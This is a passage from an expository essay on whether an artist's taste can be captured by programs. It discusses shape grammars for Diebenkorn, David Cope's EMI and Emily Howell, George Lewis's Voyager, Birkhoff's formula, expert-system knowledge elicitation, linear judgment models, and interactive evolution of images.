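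The paintings suited the method because Diebenkorn used thin, overlapping washes, which let the Kirsches work out the order in which he had put things down. The science journalist Ivars Peterson, in *Ocean Park* (2012), puts the number of rules at about 42, covering the sequence of the lines and Diebenkorn's fondness for nesting forms within forms. The Kirsches could not capture colour, texture or brushwork, so their grammar produces only the framework of lines under a painting.

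A simplified derivation, with cruder rules than the Kirsches' own, might go like this:

1. Start with a blank canvas 81 inches wide and 100 high, marked as one open region.
2. Apply a rule that divides an open region with a horizontal line near the top. With the line 15 inches down, this gives a band 15 inches high above a field 85 inches high.
3. Apply a rule that divides an open region with a vertical line near one side. With the line 10 inches from the left, the field becomes a narrow strip and a rectangle 71 inches wide.
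4. Apply a rule that cuts a band from corner to corner. The band at the top becomes two thin triangles.
5. Apply a stopping rule that removes the "open" marks.

If the first line had been 30 inches down, the strip and the rectangle would have been only 70 inches high, and the diagonal would have been steeper. The Kirsches found that the position of every line depended on the others in this way throughout the series. But the rules allow both versions and do not rank them. Diebenkorn's canvases show traces of earlier layers, so he evidently tried some arrangements and changed his mind. A line he painted over may have fit the grammar as well as the one he kept.

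Accounts of Diebenkorn's reaction differ. The Kirsches sent him some compositions and telephoned, expecting him to say that they had misunderstood. They told Bruton (1997), an artist who wrote a doctoral thesis on grammars in art, that Diebenkorn instead said, "I had the shock of recognition. Those were my compositions." Peterson, who interviewed him in the 1980s, found him gently sceptical. Diebenkorn said he was always trying to do things differently and that a picture came to life for him through surprise. "I'm not sure that the computer allows for that," he added.

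Peterson's report deserves more weight because he published it at the time, whereas the Kirsches were recalling a flattering telephone call about a decade later. But both accounts can be true, since Diebenkorn could recognise the compositions as his and still not think them worth painting. Recognition is good evidence that the grammar captured his style, at least in line. His remark about surprise was about which pictures he would keep, and he wanted those to contain something the earlier pictures did not. Cohen valued AARON's outliers for a similar reason.

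Joan Kirsch drew a stronger conclusion from the project. When Diebenkorn said, like most artists, that he had no rules, she replied that he must have some, since people recognise his work so easily. Her argument shows that his work has regularities, but not that he used them to judge it. People's handwriting is also easy to recognise, but they don't choose their words for how they look in it. Kirsch and Kirsch (1989), in *Computer Grammars for the Syntactical Analysis of Paintings*, argued that the way an artist handles formal qualities is the most lasting personal stamp. That may well be true, and useful for attributing paintings, but the stamp may not be what the artist cares about.

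When the Kirsches moved on to Joan Miró, who said he worked by intuition, they left more decisions to the program's operator. The program offered a menu of shapes from a series of his watercolours, and the operator chose among them and changed their size and character. *The Immediacy of the Artist's Mark In Shape Computation* describes a project closer to Cohen's, in which an artist applied shape grammar to their own drawing and painting. The artist could judge the results themselves, though their style was still changing during the work.

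### Bach in pieces

David Cope, a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, turned to programming in the early 1980s because he was badly blocked on an opera commission. "I couldn't figure out why C# is any better than C," he said in Engadget's *Switched on Bach* (2013). According to Garcia's *Algorithmic Music* (2015), a history written for the Computer History Museum, he first wanted a program that would write in his style so that he could say "ah, I wouldn't do that!" and then write what he would do instead. Such a program can be useful even when its music is poor, because the composer still judges the notes and a wrong one helps him find the right one.

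But Cope found that he couldn't say what his style was, so he began with Bach's. According to *David Cope and Emily* (2010), a reposted newspaper profile, he was working on a complicated rules-based program for Bach's chorales (hymns in four parts) when he had his breakthrough in 1983. He then wrote what he called "data-driven" programs, which took their patterns from scores rather than from his thoughts about what the music should be. The result was Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or EMI.

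Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who lectured widely on the program, summed up its method in Outlook India's *Sounds Like Bach* as "chop up" and "reassemble". In a simple version for chorales, the program cuts the scores into beats and records which notes each beat leads to. Suppose a beat leads to a chord with C in the bass and E, G and C above it. The program looks through its whole collection for beats that start on those four notes, picks one, and continues from the notes it leads to. The voices move smoothly across each join because Bach wrote a similar movement somewhere. If the collection contains only one suitable beat, the program has to copy Bach's continuation.

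Joins of this kind would soon produce aimless music, so EMI also matched each fragment's place in the piece. For an ending, it used material that had worked as an ending. Cope added a search for "signatures", short patterns that recur in several works by one composer, such as a favourite way of closing a phrase. The program kept these patterns whole and put them in places similar to where the composer had used them. Recombination has a long history in music. *David Cope and Experiments in Musical Intelligence* (Da Silva, 2003) includes among its precedents the *Musikalisches Würfelspiel*, a parlour game in which players threw dice to assemble a piece from ready-made bars.

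Much of the skill in EMI's music therefore came from the scores Cope gave it. He didn't have to explain how Bach moves an inner voice, because the scores contained good examples. He avoided the difficulty Cohen had with colour, where a skill had to be stated before a program could use it. But EMI needed a large body of finished work in which somebody had already made the difficult choices.

### Fooling an audience

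The best-known test of EMI took place at the University of Oregon in 1997. Steve Larson, who taught music theory there, wrote a short piece in the style of Bach. His wife, the pianist Winifred Kerner, played it for an audience, along with a piece by EMI and one by Bach. Hofstadter asked the listeners to say which was which. Garcia recounts that they thought EMI's piece was by Bach and Larson's was by the computer.

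This result is striking, but it comes from only three pieces and one audience. Hofstadter's lectures provide a broader sample. He usually played several short two-voice pieces, and about two thirds of the audience identified the genuine Bach. The listeners who got it wrong weren't always the less sophisticated ones. At the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, nearly all the composition and theory faculty mistook an EMI mazurka for Chopin and the real Chopin for the computer's.

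These tests measure whether a piece could pass as the composer's, not whether the composer would have been proud of it, and Bach is not alive to reject any of the pieces. Hofstadter worried that listeners might be reacting to shallow trademarks, and wondered whether any clear line separates those from the deeper aspects of a style. Signatures add to this worry because they are the patterns by which people recognise a composer, and EMI was designed to preserve them.

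How much Cope selected also matters, and neither Hofstadter's essay nor Garcia's history gives the number of pieces he discarded for each one played. Cope compiled EMI's first album, *Bach by Design*, himself. But he also put 5,000 of the program's Bach chorales on his website, far more than anyone would choose one by one. A random sample of those chorales would give listeners a fairer picture of the program than the best of them would.

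Cope's most informative experiment may be a less noticed one, in which he put his own music into EMI and listened for the signatures of his style in its output. He told Garcia that he was suddenly hearing the Hungarian composer György Ligeti "and not David Cope". He decided that he had borrowed too obviously, and he changed the way he composed. EMI had reproduced his style well enough for him to notice a habit he had missed for years, and he disliked it. A faithful copy of his works went against his taste because the works contained things he would have removed if he had heard them. He did finish the opera with the program's help. He said it took about two days once the program was working, though the opera premiered eight years after it was commissioned.

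### Emily Howell

Cope retired EMI in the early 2000s, partly because, by his account, musicians had little reason to study one of its sonatas closely when it could always produce another thousand. He came to think that people value a composer's works partly because there are only so many of them. EMI could not limit its own output in this way, since it had no way to select the pieces worth keeping.

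Its successor, Emily Howell, gave Cope's judgment a larger role. He started it with music that EMI had composed in imitation of composers such as Bach and Mozart. The program offered him passages, and he approved or disapproved of them. It stored musical ideas as a network of weighted links, and his responses strengthened or weakened the links used to produce a passage, making similar choices more or less likely later. Over many exchanges, the music moved closer to what he liked, and he published it under the program's name.

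Emily Howell comes closer than EMI to capturing one person's taste. Cope didn't have to state his reasons, and he could reject a passage even if it fit the style perfectly. But the published albums can't show how much the program learned, because he approved them before anyone else heard them. A better test would be to have the program predict Cope's verdicts on new passages before he judged them. If its predictions were poor, the quality of the albums would have come mainly from his continued listening and selecting.

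### An orchestra that need not follow

George Lewis, a trombonist and composer, wrote his program Voyager to improvise in concert with human players, not to reproduce a body of work. It has gone through many versions since its premiere in October 1987, according to NYU's *Timing and Phrasing in Voyager*. Because it plays live, nobody can discard its weaker output before the audience hears it, so any musical judgment has to be in the program already or come from the person playing with it.

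Lewis (1993) explains how his program Voyager works in the notes to *Voyager*, his recording with the saxophonist Roscoe Mitchell. A device turns the sound of the human player's instrument into data. The program measures features such as volume, register, note length, interval size and how often there is silence, and averages these over time. It passes many of the averages to the part that generates music. Random numbers determine much of the rest, including melody, harmony, rhythm and orchestration. They also determine whether the program reacts to the player at all and how quickly it changes what it plays.

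Suppose Mitchell plays a few quiet, high notes with long gaps between them. Based on the averages, the program could respond with sparse, soft music in the same register. But if it has just switched to ignoring the input, it may continue with something loud and dense, and Mitchell then has to decide how to respond. If he stops altogether, the program keeps playing from random numbers alone. For the 1993 recording, it had twelve instrumental parts, each of which could use any of 45 sounds that Lewis had picked from a commercial synthesizer.

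Lewis insists that Voyager is not an instrument and that a performer cannot control it. A performer who wants it to play a certain way has to work out how that kind of music is organised and start playing it. This follows from his view of improvisation, in which he sees "interaction and behavior as carriers for meaning". Notes and timbres matter less to him than how the players treat one another, and a program that always obeyed would be a poor partner however good it sounded. He has also connected the program with African American traditions in which many independent lines sound at once and none has to dominate.

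Paul Steinbeck, a music theorist who studied with Lewis, argues in *Listening to Voyager* that the program reflects its maker's aesthetic values and experience. He traces these values to the Association for the Advancement of Creative Musicians, a collective that four African American composers founded in Chicago in 1965. Lewis was a member, and members often play many instruments each. In *George Lewis's Voyager*, Steinbeck finds that the program's orchestral textures sound like an ensemble of such players. He also finds that the human and the computer have the same job, which is to take in what is happening while still making their own material.

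Lewis had written down a part of his taste that he could state, his view of how musicians should behave together. Like Cohen's advice about light and dark, it is a general principle that an experienced artist already taught or practised. The program has some of an improviser's skill, but it never compares two possible responses to decide which would sound better. Lewis says its random choices supply much of its "personality", though he decided what the program could choose from. He has also had decades to listen to each version and revise it.

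Voyager has no blind test as well established as the Oregon test of EMI, and it isn't obvious what such a test should measure. The nearest substitute is perhaps a musician's willingness to keep playing with the program. Mitchell recorded with it in 1993 and was still performing with it in 2018. But he was a close colleague of Lewis's from the same collective, so he probably shared the values built into the program. A musician who thinks an accompanist should follow the soloist might dislike Voyager for the same reasons that Mitchell enjoyed it.

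### A formula for everyone

The American mathematician George David Birkhoff had tried to write down a rule for judging beauty half a century earlier. In his book *Aesthetic Measure* (1933) he proposed that the beauty of an object is its order divided by its complexity. He wanted a measure that would hold for everyone, at least within a single class of objects such as vases or polygons.

For a polygon, complexity is the number of separate straight lines its sides lie on. Order is the sum of points for features such as symmetry and balance, minus points for features Birkhoff thought unpleasant. A square resting on one side gets 1 point for symmetry about a vertical line, 1 for balance, 2 for looking the same after a quarter turn, and 2 for fitting a grid of horizontals and verticals. Its score is 6/4, or 1.5, the highest of the ninety polygons he ranked. Any other rectangle in the same position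 looks the same only after a half turn, which earns 1 point instead of 2, so it scores 5/4, or 1.25.

Unlike the grammars, EMI or Voyager, the formula can rank one finished work above another, but it can't make the comparisons an artist makes. In the simplified Diebenkorn derivation, the strip and the large rectangle both score 1.25 whether the first line is 15 inches down or 30, because the formula ignores proportion. Adding terms could fix that, but the formula would still assume that one ranking suits everybody. Most of the taste in abstract art that Leder and colleagues measured was specific to the individual rater, and a formula that gives everyone the same answer can't predict that part.

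## What expert systems showed about getting experts to explain themselves

Unlike artists who wrote their own programs and could question themselves at any time, the engineers who built expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s had to question somebody else, usually a busy specialist in a trade the engineers had never practised.

AI researchers first hoped that one general problem-solving strategy would work for any task. In the early 1970s Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that experts are good because they know a lot about one subject. Shadbolt, in *Eliciting Expertise*, a handbook chapter on questioning experts, gives the slogan of the time as "in the knowledge lies the power". Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, described the knowledge engineer's job as acquiring a specialist's knowledge, putting it in a form a program could use, and getting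 the program to build and explain a line of reasoning.

Getting knowledge from experts delayed the rest of the work on expert systems. Feigenbaum called this problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, and the name caught on. Shaw and Gaines, in *Expertise and expert systems*, describe it as the extreme difficulty of making experts' "presumed knowledge" overt so that someone can program it. The word "presumed" fits, because engineers generally assumed that the knowledge existed in a form experts could state.

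The programs were simple. Shadbolt illustrates this with rules like those in MYCIN, a program that diagnosed infections. A temperature above 101°F counts as fever, and a white blood cell count below 2,500 as low. Fever with a low count points to a gram-negative infection, a broad class of bacterial infections, and further rules narrow that down to a specific one, such as *E. coli*. Like AARON's drawing rules, each rule has a few conditions and one consequence. The hard part is getting a doctor to supply the 2,500 threshold and to mention the patients for whom it is wrong.

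Shadbolt gives several reasons why it is hard to get experts to explain themselves. Experts have often repeated a task so many times that they no longer know what they do or why. The knowledge may also be spread over several people who disagree. Some experts, mostly academics, talk readily about the theory of their subject but may have little contact with everyday cases. Others, whom Shadbolt calls samurai, are pure performers and tend to turn any interview into a demonstration. Many painters probably belong to this second group.

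### Three ways to question an expert

Most engineers began with an interview. In a structured interview, the engineer asks for an outline of the task and then goes through it with a small stock of questions. Asking "Why would you do that?" turns a remark into a rule, and asking "Is that always the case?" reveals the rule's limits. In Shadbolt's example, a geologist says he would look at a rock's grain size. When the engineer asks why, he answers that coarse crystals mean the rock cooled slowly, deep underground. The engineer can now write the rule that if the grain size is large, the rock is plutonic, meaning it formed at depth. When the engineer asks about alternatives to coarse and fine grains, the geologist mentions glasses, which cooled too fast to have any visible structure.

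An interview can only collect what the expert can put into words, and those words may be wrong. Shadbolt reports that experts often make a valid decision but then give engineers a false account of how they reached it.

Thinking aloud, which engineers call protocol analysis, was meant to get closer to the real decision. The expert talks while working on actual cases, and the engineer later searches the transcript for rules. In another of Shadbolt's examples, a geologist picks up a specimen, remarks on its coarse grain and big crystals, and almost at once identifies it as Shap granite. He says he knows it "just because everybody's seen" it. Then he describes the pink feldspar, holds the specimen up to the window to look at the clear quartz, and picks out small flakes of black mica.

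An engineer could turn those minerals into a rule. But the geologist had named the rock before he mentioned most of them, so the rule might describe Shap granite correctly without describing how he recognized it. Talking through a task can also make an expert worse at it. Shadbolt's example is a driver who drives worse when he tries to attend to engine speed, gear and steering all at once, much as Polanyi would have predicted.

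The repertory grid, which the psychologist George Kelly developed in the 1950s to study personality, requires less of the expert. An engineer names three things and asks the expert which two are alike and how they differ from the third. An astronomer might pair Mercury with Venus, set Jupiter apart, and give size as the reason. He then rates all the planets for size from 1 to 7. The engineer names another three, and they continue until the astronomer runs out of new distinctions.

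The result is a table of ratings that a program can search for patterns. A simple measure of similarity adds up the differences between two planets' ratings. With seven distinctions, the total can be at most 42, so a total of 5 means two planets are about 88% alike. In Shadbolt's example, Neptune and Uranus are about 88% alike, Jupiter and Saturn are about 82% alike, and the two pairs then join into a group of four, the gas giants, a category the astronomer had not mentioned. The ratings also suggest rules, such as that big planets have rings, which held for seven of the eight planets it applied to.

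A computer can ask the questions because they are always the same. *Personal Construct Theory and the Transfer of Human Expertise* (Boose, 1984) describes a program that interviewed an expert without a knowledge engineer and produced a first working system in about two hours. Its interviews were a forerunner of those that language models now run.

A painter could do the same with prints. She might pair two because their edges are soft, rate the rest from soft to hard, and then rate them all for how much she likes them. The analysis would show which of her distinctions correlate with how much she likes a print. Cohen complained that he couldn't describe a colour scheme in English. The grid would have helped, because he would have had to name only one difference at a time. But it finds only differences the painter can name, and her choices may not depend on those.

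### How much the methods brought out

Engineers had little evidence for preferring one method to another until a group at Nottingham University ran a series of experiments in the late 1980s. *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques* (Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1990) compared structured interviews and thinking aloud with two more artificial tasks, card sorting and laddering. In a card sort, the expert repeatedly sorts cards into piles, using a different principle each time. In laddering, the engineer explores the expert's categories by asking for examples of a class, or for the key difference between two members, and draws a map of the answers.

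*The experimental evaluation of knowledge acquisition techniques and methods* (Shadbolt, O'Hara and Crow, 1999) describes a comparison of four techniques using sixteen archaeologists, eight of them specialists in flint tools and eight in pottery. Each expert did either an interview or a thinking-aloud session, and then either a card sort or laddering. The researchers rewrote the results as if-then rules, counted the clauses, and divided by the minutes spent on the session and its transcription. Thinking aloud was the least efficient method, but it brought out some knowledge that the others missed. The artificial tasks, card sorting and laddering, did well, partly because a card sort produces something close to a table, whereas someone has to extract the rules from a transcript.

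A count of clauses per minute doesn't show whether the clauses are true or how much is missing. The researchers had no complete set of rules to compare the real experts' answers against, since nobody knew more about the flints than the experts did. An earlier experiment avoided this problem by using 32 geology students, whose teachers could supply a full set of answers because the material was part of their course. A single student's sessions covered only about 30% of the material. The students misidentified very few rocks while thinking aloud, so they were using a good deal of knowledge they never stated. Together, the 32 students covered most of the subject. Combining people's answers in this way is useful for geology but would not help with a painter, because nobody else has her taste.

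One of Shadbolt's examples has gaps of this sort. A geologist sorted the names of eighteen rocks in seven ways, including by grain size, colour and density. Three of them, dunite, lherzolite and peridotite, went into the same pile every time, so no rule made from those piles could tell them apart. Dacite is fine-grained in the card sort but medium-grained in a laddering session elsewhere in the chapter. Shadbolt doesn't say whether the same geologist gave both answers.

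Most worryingly, when Burton and colleagues put some non-experts through the same procedures, the non-experts produced plausible sets of rules from common sense alone. A plausible rule base is therefore poor evidence that an engineer has captured anyone's expertise. The same must be true of statements about art. Someone with no eye for art could write a sensible paragraph about balance, restraint and the handling of light, and a program that followed it would have learned nothing from a painter.

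Experts were not much help in judging the methods either. Schweickert, Burton and colleagues, in *Comparing knowledge elicitation techniques*, tried an interview, a card sort and a version of twenty questions with specialists in factory lighting. In the twenty-questions task, the engineer had a problem in mind and the expert asked for whatever he needed to solve it, which showed what he looked for and in what order. According to Shadbolt, the work on lighting showed that an expert's opinion of a technique was no guide to its value. Experts often felt they were doing badly at the unfamiliar tasks even when they were giving as much information as in an interview, or more.

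### Soybeans

In a 1980 paper, Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky of the University of Illinois compared two sets of rules for diagnosing fifteen soybean diseases. They wrote one set with the help of a plant pathologist, and a learning program derived the other from 290 plants with known diseases. They then tested both sets on 340 other plants. In the figures usually quoted, the expert's rules ranked the right disease first in about 72% of cases, and the learned rules did so in about 98%.

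The learning program searched for conditions that covered the plants with one disease and excluded plants with any other. Suppose two diseases both darken the stem, but all the examples of one date from July or August and all the examples of the other date from September. "Dark stem" would cover both groups, but adding "July or August" would exclude the second, so the program would keep the two conditions together as a rule. It repeated the search until its rules covered every example.

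This is good evidence for learning from examples, but it is narrower than the two percentages suggest, because it involved one subject and one set of expert rules. The 72% measures only what the pathologist managed to state, and a pathologist looking at the plants might have done much better. People who knew soybeans also had to decide which features of a plant to record, and without that list the program would have had nothing to search. The experiment is also difficult to repeat exactly. *Soybean Disease Diagnosis* (1992), an email from a user who had trouble with the public copy of the data, includes a note on how the files differ from the paper's description.

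The learned rules were also in words, in the same if-then form as the expert's, and a pathologist could read and check them. So the knowledge missing from the expert's version could be put into words, and a program with enough cases did this where the expert had failed. A painter's choices might likewise follow a rule that she would recognise if someone showed it to her.

### Getting better without being able to say how

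A laboratory experiment can separate skill from the ability to explain it more cleanly, because the researchers write the rules and know exactly what there is to learn. *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (Berry and Broadbent, 1984) reported three experiments in which people learned to control a small simulated system and then answered written questions about it.

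The best known of these systems is a simulated sugar factory. On each turn the player chooses the size of the workforce, sees how much sugar the factory makes, and tries to keep output at a target. The computer calculates output by doubling the workforce number, subtracting the previous output, and adding a small random error. If the last output was 6 units and the player chooses a workforce of 7, the next output will be about 14 − 6, or 8. If the player leaves the workforce at 7, output then drops back to about 6. The same workforce can therefore make different amounts of sugar, contrary to what people would naturally assume, and few would guess the real rule.

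With practice, people controlled the system significantly better but did not get better at answering questions about it. Explaining the system to them improved their answers, but it improved their control only if they also had to talk through their decisions as they made them. An engineer who interviews an expert may face a similar problem, because the expert can repeat what his teachers told him, but much of what makes him good came from practice and doesn't show up in his answers.

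Dienes and Berry (1997), reviewing later work of this kind, accepted that people can learn to reach and hold a target without being able to describe freely how they do it. It is harder to tell how much of their knowledge they could report. *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?* (1997) uses the same sugar factory to discuss the difficulty of testing whether knowledge is explicit. A player may remember that choosing 7 workers worked well after an output of 6. General questions about the factory would miss that memory, but the player could report it if a question described that situation.

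Engineers can draw out such memories with the critical decision method, which the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed. An expert recalls one real incident, such as a fire, and the interviewer takes him back through it three times. On the first pass they establish the order of events, on the second the interviewer asks what he saw and heard at each point, and on the third they consider what he would have done if something had been different. An artist could go through the making of a single picture in the same way, and would probably say more than if asked about her taste in general.

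### A formula fitted to the judge

If experts can't describe how they judge, a researcher can ignore their descriptions and fit a formula to their decisions. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used the ratings of 29 clinical psychologists who had judged 861 psychiatric patients. They used eleven personality-test scores per patient to rate how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed the patients, so Goldberg could check each rating against a diagnosis.

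For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the eleven scores that best reproduced that person's ratings. He did not use the actual diagnoses to choose the weights. He then used this formula in place of the psychologist. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the true diagnosis, and the typical formula's had 0.31. The difference is small, but 86% of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologist they were based on. When Goldberg used only a seventh of the patients to find the weights, 79% of the formulas still did better than their psychologist on the rest.

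It seems odd that a copy could be better than the original. Goldberg explains it with an equation that splits a judge's accuracy into two parts:

accuracy of judge = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

- Re is how well the best possible formula of this kind predicts the diagnosis (0.46 in his data).
- G is how closely the formula fitted to the judge agrees with that best formula (0.68).
- Rs is how well the fitted formula predicts the judge's own ratings (0.77).
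- C is how far the part of the judge's ratings that the formula misses goes with the part of the diagnosis that the best formula misses (0.08).

The fitted formula's accuracy is G × Re, or 0.31. The judge applies the same weights less consistently, so multiplying by 0.77 brings that part down to 0.24. The second part of the equation adds about 0.05 for sound judgment that no simple weighting captures. The total is 0.29, close to the measured 0.28 (averages over 29 people don't multiply exactly). A psychologist who is bored, tired or ill may give the same test scores a different rating from one day to the next. The formula removes that inconsistency but also loses the extra judgment. In this case, the inconsistency lowered accuracy by about 0.07, more than the 0.05 the judgment added.

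Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, found that this explanation was incomplete. If the formula did well because it had extracted the judge's private policy, the judge's weights should beat weights from any other source. Dawes and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, tried random weights and equal weights. They chose the sign of each random weight so that better test scores always counted in a student's favour, and left its size to chance. The figures are average correlations with the true outcome.

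| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formula fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (judges at Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (judges at Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

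Random weights did about as well as the judges' own, and equal weights did better than both. So the formulas' success depended little on how much importance each judge gave to each piece of information. Dawes and Corrigan wrote that the trick is "to know what variables to look at and then know how to ...". People had to supply only the list of variables and the direction in which each one counted.

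Dawes thought that experts are much better at observing features than at combining them into a judgment. He cited a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features, and rated overall severity. The severity ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the recorded features did.

The one published exception that Dawes knew of involved 43 bank loan officers who predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. On average, the officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and the formulas fitted to their judgments classified 72% correctly. Goldberg then rescaled the financial ratios, some of which had very lopsided distributions, and found that 72% of the formulas beat the officer they were fitted to. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly, without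 any model of a loan officer.

These results are harder to apply to taste. Simple sums work when more of a feature is always better or always worse, whatever the other features are, as with a student's grades. In a picture, a vivid red can improve one colour scheme and ruin another. Cohen's rule that a red sweater makes a red background unlikely likewise makes the choice of one colour depend on another. People also agree that higher grades are better, but many of the people Higashi studied leaned the opposite way from the average on art, so a formula with random weights in the average direction would fail for all of them.

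### Sexing chicks

Some skills that look tacit may just be skills nobody has analysed yet. The standard example of a mysterious skill is telling male from female chicks on the day they hatch. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, reports that experts say in many cases they have no idea how they decide. They look at the chick's rear end and see that it is male or female. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, report that professionals sort about a thousand chicks an hour with more than 98% accuracy, looking at each for less than half a second. Biederman had tried and failed, on and off for almost twenty years, to see the difference in a published set of photographs.

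The two psychologists visited Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in fifty years. They asked him to circle the important part of each photograph rather than state a rule. Once they knew where to look, they saw that a structure about the size of a pinhead bulged in males and was flat or hollow in females. They showed Carlson a sketch of the shapes, and he agreed that this was the difference. Other sexers already called males "round" and females "pointy", but none of the five the psychologists interviewed could recall being shown a simple diagram during training. They had learned by sexing live birds while an expert checked them.

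The psychologists put the rule on a single page, with drawings, and tested it on 36 students and academics who had no experience with chicks. Everyone first classified eighteen photographs, half of them of males. Half the group then spent about a minute reading the page, and everyone classified the photographs again in a different order. The readers' accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84%, while the others' fell from 59% to 54%. Five professionals, with an average of 24 years in the job, classified 72% of the same photographs correctly.

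The page had not made anyone a better chick sexer than the professionals. The photographs showed rare and difficult types, and no professional had ever worked from photographs. With a live chick, a sexer can press gently and watch the structure change shape. One photograph made a hollow look like a bulge, and all five professionals got it wrong. Biederman and Shiffrar thought it highly unlikely that people who had read the page could match professionals in a hatchery, where much of the skill is manual.

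The photographs people got wrong are better evidence that the page taught the real skill. Before the novices read it, their pattern of errors correlated only weakly with the professionals' (0.21), and afterwards the correlation was 0.82. The novices now found the same chicks hard as the professionals did, presumably because they were looking at the same thing.

Carlson could point to what he was looking at, and two psychologists with a theory of how vision works could describe it without needing him to state a rule. An expert's inability to explain a skill is therefore a weak reason for calling it tacit, unless someone else has also looked hard for the explanation. A patient outsider might find similar cues in a painter's choices. But the sexers all used much the same cue, which the psychologists could look for in any chick, while a painter's cues may be hers alone.

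### Checking the answer

Except in the studies that compared questioning methods, researchers could tell who was right without asking the expert. When chick sexers disagreed about a bird, they cut it open to check. Hatcheries also gave sexers a strong incentive to be accurate. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake. A sexer who sorted a thousand chicks there earned $6.40 at 99% accuracy but owed the hatchery 80 cents at 97%.

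No outside fact can settle a question of taste the way opening a chick settles its sex. If the aim is to copy one painter's taste, her verdict is the right answer, so a program can't beat her the way the learned rules beat the pathologist's or Goldberg's formulas beat the psychologists. Pooling several judges doesn't help either. The average of Goldberg's 29 psychologists reached 0.35, better than the typical formula, because they were all trying to find the same fact about the patient. Averaging the verdicts of 29 painters would give a worse description of each painter's taste.

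A formula might still be a more reliable guide to a painter's taste than her own scores from a single day. Suppose she scores the same prints on many days, and the scores from any two days have a correlation of 0.8. If the differences are random, one day's scores will have a correlation of about 0.89 (the square root of 0.8) with her long-run average, so the formula's scores would need a higher correlation than that with the same average. Researchers could test this by having her rate the same prints repeatedly, with enough time in between for her to forget her earlier scores.

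The calculation only makes sense if the painter's taste doesn't change. Cohen's choices varied over the years because he was looking for things that led somewhere new, and averaging them would have removed what he was looking for. An engineer whose soybean rules fail can check the plants to find out which rule is wrong. If a painter rejects a print that her rules recommend, the engineer can only ask her why, and she may not know whether the rules misstated her taste or her taste has changed.

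## Taste learned from an artist's ratings

People who think a machine can learn taste from examples ask the artist only to choose, and have a program find what the choices have in common. A painter's rejection of a print is a fact about her taste even if she can't explain it. Asking only for choices also avoids interviews, in which artists may give plausible rules and mistaken explanations. Goldberg fitted formulas to clinical psychologists' judgments in much the same way, but those judgments were based on a short list of test scores. A picture has no such list, so the engineer also needs a way to describe it.

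### Breeding pictures

Early programs that worked from an artist's choices didn't try to predict them, so they needed no description of the pictures. In the mid-1980s the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote a program that drew branching figures, which he called biomorphs, from a small set of numbers. The user picked a figure, and the program drew slightly altered copies to pick from next. The artist William Latham and his collaborator Stephen Todd used the same idea to design computer sculptures. Artists and researchers call the method interactive evolution.

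Sims (1991), in *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics*, explained the method step by step. Karl Sims, who worked for the computer maker Thinking Machines, grew three-dimensional plants from 21 numbers that controlled such things as branching and scale. With each number adjusted to run from 0 to 1, a round goes like this:

1. The program shows the user a group of 20 to 40 plants.
2. The user picks the one or two she likes best.
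3. The program makes new sets of numbers. From one parent, it copies each number but gives it a 20% chance of shifting by a random amount, up to 0.4 in either direction. From two parents, it usually takes each number from one or the other at random.
4. It grows a plant from each new set and shows the user the results.

At those rates, about four of the 21 numbers change in a typical copy, and a number that was 0.5 can become anything from 0.1 to 0.9. The offspring therefore look different enough for a person to prefer one over another, while most of the parent's settings stay the same.

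Sims also bred abstract images from formulas that give a colour for every point in the picture. A mutation might replace an absolute value with a cosine, or put the whole formula inside a new one. Formulas could grow longer over the generations and produce kinds of pictures that no fixed set of parameters would. The user didn't have to read the formulas or understand how the program made its images.

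This method requires very little of an artist, but the program doesn't learn her taste. Her pick determines which numbers the program copies next, and the program doesn't record what her picks had in common. Once she leaves, it has no basis for choosing one plant over another.

*Deep Learning of Individual Aesthetics* (McCormack and Lomas, 2020), the journal version of their study of Lomas's cell forms, lists the known drawbacks of interactive evolution. Users tire quickly and can compare only about 16 to 25 candidates at a time. They also don't know what else the system could produce, which makes their judgments inconsistent and their exploration patchy. A user will probably stop early, but even fifty rounds of 25 pictures would show her only 1,250. A system with twelve parameters has 531,441 combinations even if each parameter has only three settings, so she would have seen about a quarter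 of one per cent of them.

A pick also shows only that a picture was the best of its group, which may have been a poor one. Baker and Seltzer (1994), in *Evolving Line Drawings*, found their program engaging for exploration but found it very difficult to evolve a drawing towards a set goal. McCormack and Lomas note that an artist's standard may not be well defined, because it changes as she works. Cohen's standard changed when he chose untypical images that pointed to where he wanted to go next.

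One remedy for tiredness is to train a model on the user's judgments so that it can continue when she stops. Baluja, Pomerleau and Jochem (1994) made an early attempt in *Towards Automated Artificial Evolution for Computer-generated Images*, using five neural network designs. They wanted the program to evolve images like those a user had evolved by hand, and they reported both successes and shortcomings. Engineers of the time had no networks already trained on millions of pictures, so a network had to learn about images in general from the same few judgments that were supposed to teach it one person's taste.

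### Lomas's cell forms

By 2020 such networks were freely available, and Lomas had spent several weeks growing his cell forms and rating 1,774 pictures of them from 0 to 10. He had also sorted the pictures by appearance into categories such as "brain", "balloon", "worms" and "mess". He made the ratings as part of his normal work as an artist, which makes them better evidence than scores that volunteers give to unfamiliar pictures in a laboratory.

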